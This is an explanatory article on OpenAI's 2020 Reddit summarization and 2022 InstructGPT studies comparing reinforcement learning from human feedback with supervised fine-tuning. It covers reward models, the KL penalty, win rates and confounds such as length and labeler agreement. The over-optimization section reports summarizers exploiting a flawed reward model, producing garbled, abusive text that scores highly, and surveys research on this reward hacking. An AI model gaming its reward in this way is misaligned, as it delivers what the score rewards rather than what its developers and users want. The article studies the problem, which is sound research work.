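# OpenAI's early comparisons of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning: summarization (2020) and InstructGPT (2022)

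## What is RLHF, and what is it being compared with?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI published two influential tests of the method. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts and reported that a small model trained this way beat a supervised model ten times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, called the result InstructGPT, and reported that people preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. The larger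 model in the 2020 comparison had already been trained on human-written summaries, whereas the larger model in 2022 had no fine-tuning.

### Base models and imitation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The starting text is called the prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 1.3B model has 1.3 billion.

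A base model has trained only on this next-token task. The base models in the 2020 paper trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. This makes a model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at following instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175B GPT-3 in French to write a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. That would be a plausible continuation if the instruction came from a page of writing exercises. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 can perform such tasks with more careful prompting.

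Careful prompting is the easiest remedy, and both papers include it as a baseline. In 2020 the researchers filled the prompt with example posts and good summaries of them. In 2022 they put a short prefix with examples before the user's instruction. This baseline is called prompted GPT-3 in the later comparisons.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the base model's parameters by continuing its next-token training on demonstrations, which are answers people supply for the model to imitate. The demonstrations for summarization were free because Reddit users often end a long post with their own "TL;DR". After filtering, the dataset contained 123,169 posts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid contractors called labelers, who write example answers or judge outputs. The resulting training set covered about 13,000 prompts.

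OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the 2020 work, explains why another method might do better than supervised fine-tuning. Developers usually want a model to give good answers, but supervised fine-tuning trains it to give human-like ones. Stiennon and colleagues divide this problem into three parts.

Training a model to imitate demonstrations doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose a demonstration says that a couple broke up in March. A model that gives a higher probability to "May" has invented a fact, and one that gives a higher probability to "split up" has picked a synonym, but the training objective doesn't penalize the invented fact more for being the worse mistake.

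Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model to copy bad examples, because the objective pushes it to give probability to every demonstration in the dataset, including TL;DRs that people wrote carelessly.

Finally, errors can compound. During training, the model always predicts the next token of something a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. One odd phrase puts it in a context unlike any it trained on, so the next token is a little worse, and the text drifts. Better ways of choosing tokens can help, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that they introduce repetition and other oddities.

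All of this is a case for expecting a gap. How big the gap is takes an experiment.

### From comparisons to scores

In RLHF, people judge which answer is better instead of writing the answer themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed this approach on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A contractor watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. In some domains, people found this easier than giving a numerical score. The approach also works for things a judge can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and they too found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving absolute scores.

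In the 2020 paper, a labeler compared two summaries of a Reddit post and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how confident they were. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. In 2022, labelers instead ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so a labeler can provide many comparisons after reading the prompt once.

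The reward model turns these choices into scores. It starts as a copy of an SFT model whose output layer now gives a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Training then adjusts its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt (or post), *y_w* is the output the labeler preferred, and *y_l* is the one the labeler rejected. *D* is the collection of comparisons, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters *θ*, gives output *y* the score *r_θ(x,y)* for prompt *x*. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can be used as a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

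If the two outputs get equal scores, σ gives 0.5 and the pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. The contribution falls to 0.31 if the preferred output scores one point higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred outputs and lowers those of rejected ones, with the strongest push where the model has the order wrong. The 2022 version also averages over all the pairs from one ranking and processes them together, because shuffling them in as separate examples made the reward model overfit.

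Statisticians know this setup as the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents it as the canonical way to build a reward model. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and a single score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. The researchers set zero to the average score of the human-written reference summaries (the TL;DRs) in 2020, and to the average score of the labelers' demonstrations in 2022.

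### Log-odds, and why a win rate needs an opponent

In one example from the 2020 paper, a labeler made a small edit to a summary of a post about acne scars and weight, and the reward model's score rose by 1.0. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score difference gives the odds that a labeler would prefer the edited summary, here 2.718 to 1. The reward model therefore predicts that labelers would choose the edited summary about 73% of the time (2.718/3.718).

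If people prefer one output with probability *p*, the reward model is trained to match a score difference equal to the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. Going from 50% to 73% therefore takes the same change in score difference as going from 73% to 88%, although the first is a bigger change in percentage points. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Their model also assumes a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better choice is obvious.

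A win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's output to that of a stated opponent. As in chess, it means little without knowing the opponent, since a player who wins 85% of her games could be a grandmaster or a strong child at a school club. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. These win rates are 1.73 and 0.90 in log-odds. Because InstructGPT was the same in both comparisons, the difference of about 0.84 estimates how much the prefix helped GPT-3. If log-odds added up perfectly, prompted GPT-3 would beat plain GPT-3 in roughly 70% of comparisons.

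Win rates from separate comparisons can't be combined perfectly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the outputs of 20 models and found that the ranking depended on which model served as the common opponent. Their main judge was a language model, so the size of the effect may differ with human judges. Still, the result is a reason to treat a win rate inferred through a third model as a rough estimate, and to prefer a direct comparison where one exists.

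The two OpenAI papers measure win rates against different baselines. The 2020 paper compares each model's summary with the reference summary, while the 2022 paper compares each model's answer with that of the 175B SFT model. A 60% win rate in one paper is therefore not comparable to a 60% win rate in the other.

### PPO and the KL penalty

The last stage of RLHF needs no new human labels. The model being trained, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, starts from the SFT model. It generates a complete answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in both papers, then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers that scored better than expected become more probable and those that scored worse become less probable. The expected score comes from another network, the value function, which learns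 to predict the score while the answer is still incomplete. In 2020 the researchers ran this cycle for a million summaries. Because the reward model does the scoring, this stage can use posts that have no human-written summary, so the researchers could draw on 287,790 posts, more than twice as many as they had for supervised fine-tuning.

The reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited range of outputs, and PPO will train the language model to produce whatever scores well, including text no person would like. OpenAI gives an example from a summarizer that was optimized too heavily against its reward model. In the post being summarized, a 28-year-old wonders whether he has left it too late to start gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with an obscene demand to change a policy that the post never mentions.

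To hold this in check, both papers subtract a penalty from the score. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score, as before. π^RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters *φ*, gives to the whole answer *y* after prompt *x*. π^SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original supervised model, which stays frozen, gives to the same answer. The logarithm of their ratio is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when training has made the answer more likely. The number *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

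Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their main models. If training has made a summary 1,000 times more likely than it was under the SFT model, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.35 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the summary's score beats the alternatives by more than that. The average log ratio over the trained model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The final 1.3B summarizer had moved far from the SFT model, with a divergence of 18 and an average penalty of 0.9 points per summary. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

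In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that plain PPO made the model worse at some public language tests, so they added next-token updates on pretraining text to the PPO training. They call this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in their paper means this version unless they specify otherwise.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

In these papers, RLHF builds on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than replacing it. The RLHF models started as SFT models and were then trained with PPO against a reward model learned from human comparisons. "RLHF works" could therefore answer any of three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

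Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 tests whether a tuned model beats a base model. A win is evidence for the training as a whole, including the demonstrations, but it can't show which part of the training was responsible. SFT alone might also have beaten GPT-3.

Testing whether RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires comparing it with a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. A fair test also needs similar human effort on both sides, since more paid labor tends to help whatever form it takes. Stiennon and colleagues say they did not collect an equally expensive set of demonstrations because the cost was prohibitive.

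Soon after the 2020 paper appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether reinforcement learning was better than other ways of using the same comparisons. The post, *on learning to summarize*, argued that the paper joined two almost unrelated ideas, learning what people prefer and training with reinforcement learning. On this view, the paper's three complaints about imitation don't show that PPO in particular is needed. Labelers could mark the offending words directly, low-quality data is a problem for comparisons too, and any method that trains on the model's own samples can address drift. nostalgebraist ran no experiment, but the argument is sound, and OpenAI's researchers were open to alternatives. They tried best-of-N, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, and Ouyang and colleagues list other options, including simply imitating a subset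 of the comparison data.

The table sets out which models each paper had available for answering these questions.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2020 | March 2022 |
| Task | Summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens; news articles as a transfer test | Following instructions, mostly from users of OpenAI's API |
| RLHF model sizes | 1.3B, 6.7B | 1.3B, 6B, 175B |
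| SFT model sizes | 1.3B, 3B, 6.7B, 13B | 1.3B, 6B, 175B |
| Other baselines | Base models with example summaries in the prompt; reference summaries | GPT-3; prompted GPT-3; GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public instruction datasets, FLAN and T0 |
| Opponent for the main win rates | Reference summary | 175B SFT model |

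## How much better were the 2020 summaries trained on human feedback?

The 2020 experiment was OpenAI's second attempt to train summarizers on human feedback. In the first, labelers preferred the feedback-trained model to a supervised one on 97% of Reddit posts. The researchers didn't trust that result, and their doubts led to many of the changes they made for 2020.

### The 2019 model that learned to copy

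Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774M-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their main model for each dataset used 60,000 labels, each one a labeler's choice of the best of four summaries. During training, the researchers kept collecting labels, so that labelers were always judging summaries close to the model's current output, and retrained the reward model 19 times.

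This model went straight from next-token training to reinforcement learning, without supervised training on human-written summaries. The researchers compared it with a model fine-tuned on the full set of human summaries, and with a model that had the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested the reference summaries and a baseline called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source. For each pairing, three labelers judged summaries of 1,024 posts or articles, and the majority decided the result.

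| Summaries from | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate, out of 30 (Reddit / news) | How often the feedback-only model beat them (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | |
| Supervised | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised, then feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Reference summaries | 1% / 3% | not checked | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences | all | not checked | 45% / 40% |

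The feedback-only model beat everything except a baseline that copied three sentences from the source text, and it mostly copied too. It did choose what to copy, and Ziegler and colleagues call such models "smart copiers". Across all Reddit posts, 28.3% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, compared with 0.2% when the post began with a word like "hi" or "okay".

Sentences copied from the source are usually accurate. The supervised and combined models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so a careful labeler could well have preferred the model that copied.

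That can't be the full explanation, because the labelers also rejected the human-written references almost every time. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers found those references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They attributed the rejections to labelers wanting to work fast and using the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The reward model learned this rule from the labels, so the summarizer learned to copy.

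The agreement rates fit this account. When two researchers each picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 61% of the time, and chance would give 25%. A researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. (The paper's main text says 46%, but its appendix gives that number for two labelers.)

ROUGE, an automatic measure, gave yet another ranking. It scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with the reference, and it ranked the combined model first and the feedback-only model below the supervised one. ROUGE naturally favors models trained on the references, so this ranking isn't conclusive. Still, in 2019, whether feedback beat supervised fine-tuning depended on who or what judged the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since a high score may only show that the model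 has learned their habits.

### What the 2020 team changed

Most of the changes were to the labeling. In 2019, OpenAI had relied on the labeling company Scale AI, whose workers had about half an hour to return each judgment for use in an ongoing training run. Quality control was hard at that speed, and the researchers often discovered bad data only after a run had finished. Stiennon and colleagues switched to sending out comparisons in large batches. After each batch, they retrained the models on everything collected so far and included summaries from the new models in the next batch.

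OpenAI hired about 80 contractors as labelers and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which gave them much less reason to rush. The researchers trained them with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls and tracked how often each labeler's choices matched the researchers' own.

In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Each comparison was a choice between two summaries, so chance is 50% and the figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019. A fairer comparison is how far labelers got from chance toward the rate at which researchers agreed with each other. They got about a third of the way in 2019 and all the way in 2020.

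The 2020 models were also larger, and reinforcement learning now began from a supervised summarizer instead of the base model. In 2019, starting from a supervised summarizer had led to far less copying but many more errors. Stiennon and colleagues also used separate networks for the value function and the summarizer.

OpenAI's own contractors supplied both the training comparisons and the final evaluations, so the model was still judged by the people who trained it. Their judgments are more credible, though, because they now followed a standard that the researchers had written down and could check. That standard defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read it.

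### The result on Reddit

The posts came from a public collection of about three million. The researchers kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and more than half of the remaining posts were from r/relationships. To limit the effect of length on people's judgments, they also kept only posts whose TL;DR was between 24 and 48 tokens long and required the models' summaries to stay under 48 tokens.

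Labelers compared summaries from the current model, the supervised model it started from, the reference summaries and various baselines. The researchers used the resulting 64,832 comparisons to train feedback models with 1.3B and 6.7B parameters. The supervised models had up to 13B.

Labelers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the 13B supervised model. They preferred the 6.7B feedback model's summaries to the references 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for summary length.

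The reference TL;DRs are a useful comparison because the supervised models were trained to imitate them. A model that did this perfectly would win half the time, since its summaries would be indistinguishable from the references. The largest supervised model already won 43% of the time, so making it larger would probably have brought only limited gains. Some gain was still possible because a model that always picks likely words can avoid some of the carelessness of individual writers. The feedback models could pass 50% because nothing in their reward required them to write like the person who wrote the post.

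How often would people prefer the small feedback model to the large supervised one if they saw the two side by side? Each model faced only the reference, but the log-odds give an estimate:

$$\ln\frac{0.61}{0.39} - \ln\frac{0.43}{0.57} \approx 0.45 - (-0.28) = 0.73$$

A difference of 0.73 in log-odds corresponds to a win rate of about 67%, so if log-odds add, labelers would prefer the 1.3B feedback model's summary to the supervised model's about two times in three. This figure is inferred rather than measured, and the true one could be higher or lower. It may be too low because TL;DRs vary so much in quality. Both models will usually beat a very careless TL;DR and often lose to a very good one, so those comparisons show little of the difference between the models.

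Two in three is a solid advantage for a model a tenth of the size, though far below the 97% of 2019. The smaller number is better evidence because the researchers had reason to think it measured the quality of the summaries and not just how much of the post they copied word for word. By the same calculation, going from the 1.3B to the 6.7B feedback model added 0.40 in log-odds, so size still mattered after training on feedback.

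Labelers also rated each summary from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7B feedback model got a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. It scored higher on every dimension, most clearly on coverage.

These ratings are probably the best single measure of the gain, since they compare models of equal size and score each summary on its own. Even so, more than half of the feedback model's summaries fell short of a perfect score, and some contained factual errors. OpenAI cautioned that the models had probably not reached human level, because the human summaries used for comparison were TL;DRs written quickly at the end of posts, which are far from the best a person can write.

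Reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days, on top of the time contractors spent giving feedback. The supervised models had no equally expensive set of new demonstrations to learn from.

### The same models on news articles

A model could do well on Reddit posts by learning only what these labelers liked in Reddit summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues also tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. These articles are more than twice as long as the posts and written in a very different style. The models trained on human feedback had seen news during pretraining, but all their comparisons and reinforcement learning had used Reddit posts.

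The models trained on human feedback wrote news summaries with about half as many tokens as those from models trained on news. This difference would have made head-to-head choices hard to interpret, so labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7 instead.

| Source of the summary | Learned to summarize from | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | no training | 6.23 |
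| T5, a Google model | news | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries | written by people | 5.54 |
| 6.7B supervised | news | 5.4 |
| 6.7B feedback | Reddit | 5.25 |
| 6.7B base model | no fine-tuning | 4.6 |
| 6.7B supervised | Reddit | 4.41 |

The closest comparison is between the two 6.7B models trained on Reddit. The one trained with human feedback scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised one. The supervised model scored slightly below the base model, so learning to imitate TL;DRs did not help with news and may have done some harm. What the feedback model learned from the comparisons carried over to news well enough to bring it within 0.15 points of a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. OpenAI reports that the feedback model would beat the reference summaries at equal length.

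The top row is awkward for everybody. Copying three sentences takes no training at all, and it beat every model and the human references.

In 2019, labelers' preference for copied sentences had looked like evidence of lazy labeling. The 2020 labelers were well trained and closely monitored, and they still preferred the copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues examined a sample of 143 of these judgments to find out why. Length was part of the reason, since the copied sentences were about 50% longer than the references and so covered more, but they were still modestly ahead after an adjustment for length.

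Problems with the references explained the rest. In 20 of the 143 cases, the labeler had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had written them as "highlights" for readers who had already seen the headline, and the dataset doesn't include headlines. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. Some of what looked like poor judgment by the labelers in 2019 may therefore have been due to flawed news references. This doesn't explain the 2019 results on Reddit, where the researchers had read the references and thought them better.

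The news test is good evidence that the 2020 models trained on human feedback transferred better than those trained by imitation, but weak evidence that the summaries were good in absolute terms.

### What happens when the reward goes too far

All of these results are for models with a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their supervised starting points. Stiennon and colleagues tested other divergences by training a series of models with weaker and stronger KL penalties and having labelers compare each model's summaries with the references.

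Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries roughly as much as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, the predicted win rate kept rising, while the actual win rate lagged behind it and then fell. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most extreme model had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model and produced garbled abuse like that in OpenAI's gymnastics example. The best samples in the series had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human references, and optimizing for higher scores made the summaries worse.

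This experiment used an earlier reward model than the final one, so it doesn't show exactly where the final summarizers fell on their own curve. But it does show that the advantage over supervised fine-tuning depends on the strength of the penalty. With a weak enough penalty, the same comparisons and algorithm would have produced a summarizer that lost to the supervised model.

This failure is easy to run into. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment with open models, and two of their 1B runs reached divergences of around 50 and 85. Both runs received high rewards, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries were whole sentences with the spaces removed.

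Tracing the full curve with human labelers is expensive because each point needs many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, treating its scores as the truth and calling it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, as is ordinarily done with human labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

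The gold score rose and then fell, as in 2020, and simple formulas fitted it well. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let *a* and *b* be constants fitted separately for each method. The gain in gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In both formulas, *a* describes how quickly optimization improves the model at first and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) for best-of-N and at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas also imply a point where the gain falls to zero, beyond which the model is worse than it was before optimization. For best-of-N, this point is at twice the peak value of *d*, or four times the divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is at *e* times the peak value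 of *d*, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b*, so the models trained against them peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than guessing. The size of the language model had surprisingly little effect on when the peak came. A 6B model started from a higher level and gained less from optimization than a 1.2B model, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

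The KL penalty gave no more protection than stopping early would have. At the same divergence, models trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty in the 2020 experiment mainly set the stopping point.

Gao and colleagues point out that noise in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall, even if heavy optimization selects lucky errors. If the noise is independent of true quality and well behaved (normally distributed, say), outputs with higher proxy scores are still better on average, though by less than the proxy predicts. The curve would flatten but never turn down. For true quality to fall, the errors must be unusually extreme, or must get worse on the kinds of text that optimization leads to, such as text unlike anything the labelers compared.

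Optimizing against a flawed reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every output. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm, however many there are. Other kinds of error can make quality decline from the start. The damage depends on whether the reward model overrates the outputs that optimization finds.

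The problem also occurs with methods other than PPO. Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

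That leaves the question of how far a given set of comparisons can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model of the problem and then test it with a 70B reward model in the role of the human. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

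Moving further from the starting model helps as long as *K* is smaller than log *M*. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and moving further risks over-optimization. The square-root-of-log form closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and three sizes of proxy.

For the 64,832 comparisons of 2020, log *M* is about 11, not far below the divergence of 14 to 18 at which the final summarizers stopped. The match is only suggestive, because the law describes how the gain grows but leaves out constant factors, and because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The law also implies that collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise log *M* only from 11 to 13, and the best achievable gain by about 10%.

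## What did the 2020 summarization comparison control for?

The supervised and feedback models started from the same base models, were given the same posts and length limit, and were compared against the same reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations for the gap in performance or measured their effects. They did not collect a better set of human-written summaries to train the supervised model on, and this omission matters most for interpreting the result.

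### Length

Summaries had a firm limit of 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues ran OpenAI's original summarizer and found that it always finished within that limit. They suspect OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that hadn't ended by then, which would have taught the model to finish in time.

Summaries could still vary in length within that limit. According to OpenAI, the labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models converged on the longest length allowed. This preference is reasonable because a longer summary can cover more of the post, but someone who wanted a quick gist might prefer a shorter one. The tendency is slight in the training comparisons, where Huang and colleagues found a median of 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones.

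The reward model exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, and checked whether other people preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training with PPO therefore favored longer summaries than the labelers wanted.

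To estimate how much of the gain came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. Here it predicted which of two summaries a labeler would prefer from just two features: who or what wrote each summary, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In symbols, the natural form is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(a_i - a_j + b\,\log\frac{L_i}{L_j}\Big)$$

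where *a_i* is the strength of source *i* (a model, or the Reddit users who wrote the references), *L_i* is the length of its summary, and *b* measures how much labelers favor length. The function σ is the same one as in the reward model's loss. After fitting *a* and *b* to the labelers' choices, the researchers set the log length ratio to zero, as it would be for two equally long summaries. What remains, σ(*a_i* − *a_j*), is the estimated win rate at equal length.

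Correcting for length lowers the feedback models' win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 points, leaving the 6.7B model at about 65%. Stiennon and colleagues also report that length explains about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7B.

If the 6.7B supervised model did about as well as the 13B one, which won 43% of the time, the gap between it and the feedback model was about 27 points, and a third of that is about 9. The drop in the feedback model's win rate accounts for 5 of those points. The other 4 must come from a rise in the supervised model's win rate, which suggests that its summaries were shorter than the references.

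A rough version of the same adjustment would lower the 1.3B feedback model's headline result from 61% to about 56%. If the 13B supervised model also gained 4 points, it would rise to 47%. The small model's inferred head-to-head win rate would then fall from about 67% to about 59%. These estimates rest on other estimates, but they suggest that the small model would keep an advantage, though a fairly modest one.

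The length correction assumes that extra length is worth the same whoever wrote the summary and whatever the post, which is probably not quite true. It may also remove too much. A model that uses ten more tokens to mention the key fact has written a better summary, but the regression attributes some of that improvement to length. This could matter here because the feedback model gained most on coverage. The researchers also compared summaries across a range of lengths, and the feedback model did better than the supervised baseline throughout, so length can't explain all of its advantage. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied the question on other tasks, where PPO also made outputs much longer.

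### Was the supervised model a fair opponent?

A supervised model can lose a comparison because of how its developers sample from it, mainly because of the temperature they choose. At temperature zero, a program always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of temperatures, so a poor choice of temperature is unlikely to explain the supervised model's losses.

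The researchers also checked their training procedure with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Their 6.7B supervised model for news summaries scored better than the best published systems of mid-2019, so it is unlikely that they had done the supervised training badly. This result is weaker evidence about the Reddit models, and ROUGE had already proved a poor guide to people's preferences in 2019.

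One NeurIPS reviewer of OpenAI's paper called the baselines "worthy" but wanted more comparisons with other summarizers, particularly Google's PEGASUS. Stiennon and colleagues explain in an appendix that they left PEGASUS out because it had only about 500M parameters and its developers had found its summaries of similar Reddit posts worse than the human references. The OpenAI team had a limited budget for human evaluation and thought its own, much larger supervised models were stronger baselines, which seems right.

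The comparison did not control for numerical precision. The feedback models stored their parameters as 32-bit numbers, while the supervised models for Reddit had trained with less precise 16-bit ones. The researchers had found that 32-bit parameters helped reinforcement learning, but they forgot to make the supervised models match before the human evaluations. They estimate that 32-bit parameters would have improved the supervised models' training loss by less than a 20% increase in model size would have. That is much smaller than the tenfold difference in size that the feedback model overcame.

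### How reliable were the judges?

The labelers' agreement with researchers fell from 77% to 73% on the comparisons behind the main Reddit result. Many of the choices were close, so some disagreement was to be expected. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), which reused the 2020 data, gives two examples. In one, 22 people judged two summaries of a post about planning a road trip and split 11 to 11. In the other, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

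How often the researchers agreed with each other also depended on which summaries they were comparing. They agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with the reference, and about 65% when both summaries came from the same feedback model. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed about 95% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

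Careless or random judgments would make the gap between the models look smaller. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each judge finds it 84% of the time. Two such judges would agree on 73% of comparisons, which is the agreement rate in the main evaluation. A model whose summaries were better 80% of the time would win only about 70% of the votes. This example is simplified, because some disagreements are differences of taste, but noise alone can't explain why the feedback models won.

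Labelers' agreement with researchers shows that they applied OpenAI's definition of a good summary consistently. But the supervised models may still have had no chance to learn that definition, so the judges' shared taste could have put them at a disadvantage.

### The missing demonstrations

The two kinds of model learned from different people:

| | Supervised model | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|
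| Wrote the summaries it imitated | Reddit users | Reddit users |
| Supplied further training data | nobody | OpenAI's trained labelers |
| Paid human work in its training data | none | thousands of hours |
| Judged its summaries | OpenAI's trained labelers | OpenAI's trained labelers |

The Reddit users had never seen OpenAI's instructions. They wrote summaries to end their own posts, often with a joke or a plea for advice, and the supervised model learned to do the same. The feedback model started with the same training, but then learned from the choices of OpenAI's trained labelers, who also judged the summaries in the comparison.

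nostalgebraist compared this to evaluating a model on its training data. To nostalgebraist the feedback model's win established only that "if you train on what they like, they like the result more." Anything else would have meant that the method had failed completely.

This is a little harsh. The models hadn't seen either set of posts before evaluation, and the reward model could have failed to learn the labelers' standard, or PPO could have exploited the reward model's errors, as happened in the over-optimized runs. The labelers' standard was also sensible, and most readers would recognize it. But nostalgebraist is right that the experiment confounds the method with the source of the data. The news test has the same problem, because the same labelers judged it and, of the models compared, only the feedback model had learned from their judgments.

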